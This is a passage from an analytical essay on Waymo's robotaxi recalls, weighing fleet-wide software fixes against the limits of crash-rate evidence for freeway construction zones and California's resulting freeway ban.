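On this evidence, the recalls could be signs that the correction system works. Waymo finds a fault, reports it and updates thousands of cars in about two weeks, which no carmaker could do if owners had to bring their cars to a garage. An update also corrects how the whole fleet handles hazards such as backwards-towed pickups, which human drivers each have to learn about separately. When Waymo's safety board considered the school-bus recall, it also looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses illegally, which is a fair comparison.

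However, crash rates leave out most of the events behind the freeway recalls. A car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds miles to Waymo's record and no crashes, so the trip improves the average. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. With only 11 of them, that is little reassurance. Even if 24% of such incursions ended in a collision, the chance of 11 in a row without one would still be about 5%:

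0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05

The 11 incidents were not independent either, since several cars may have entered the same closure when the workers happened to be elsewhere.

The crash record is also better evidence about city streets than about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 and has suspended them twice since. Crashes at freeway speeds are more severe, and a low crash rate on surface streets doesn't show how the cars would do among road workers at 65 mph.

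Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, argued in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving vehicles should be held to a higher standard. Road workers are a good reason to agree, because they didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi, and a lower crash rate elsewhere in the city doesn't protect them from a car that drives between the cones. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

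A less favourable reading of the recalls is that the public meets hazards before the designers do. This is nearly unavoidable for events as rare as the backwards-towed pickup, but in several other recalls Waymo had already identified the hazard. At the freeway launch, software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Within a year, construction zones had led to a recall, and a police traffic break had helped to get the cars banned from California's freeways. In the recall over gates and chains, Waymo stated that it had marked such barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes before NHTSA began its investigation.

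In those cases, the company needed stronger evidence that its cars could handle the hazards already on its list, and a stricter rule for keeping the cars away from those hazards until they could. A better list would not have helped much. A fleet that large will inevitably meet new situations, but roadworks are common enough for test drivers to visit every week.

California's order follows roughly this distinction. It lets Waymo operate on surface streets, where its crash record is strongest, but bars its driverless cars from freeways, where it can test only with trained staff behind the wheel. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can test the first two against a list of examples, but the DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough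 for "other roadway situations".
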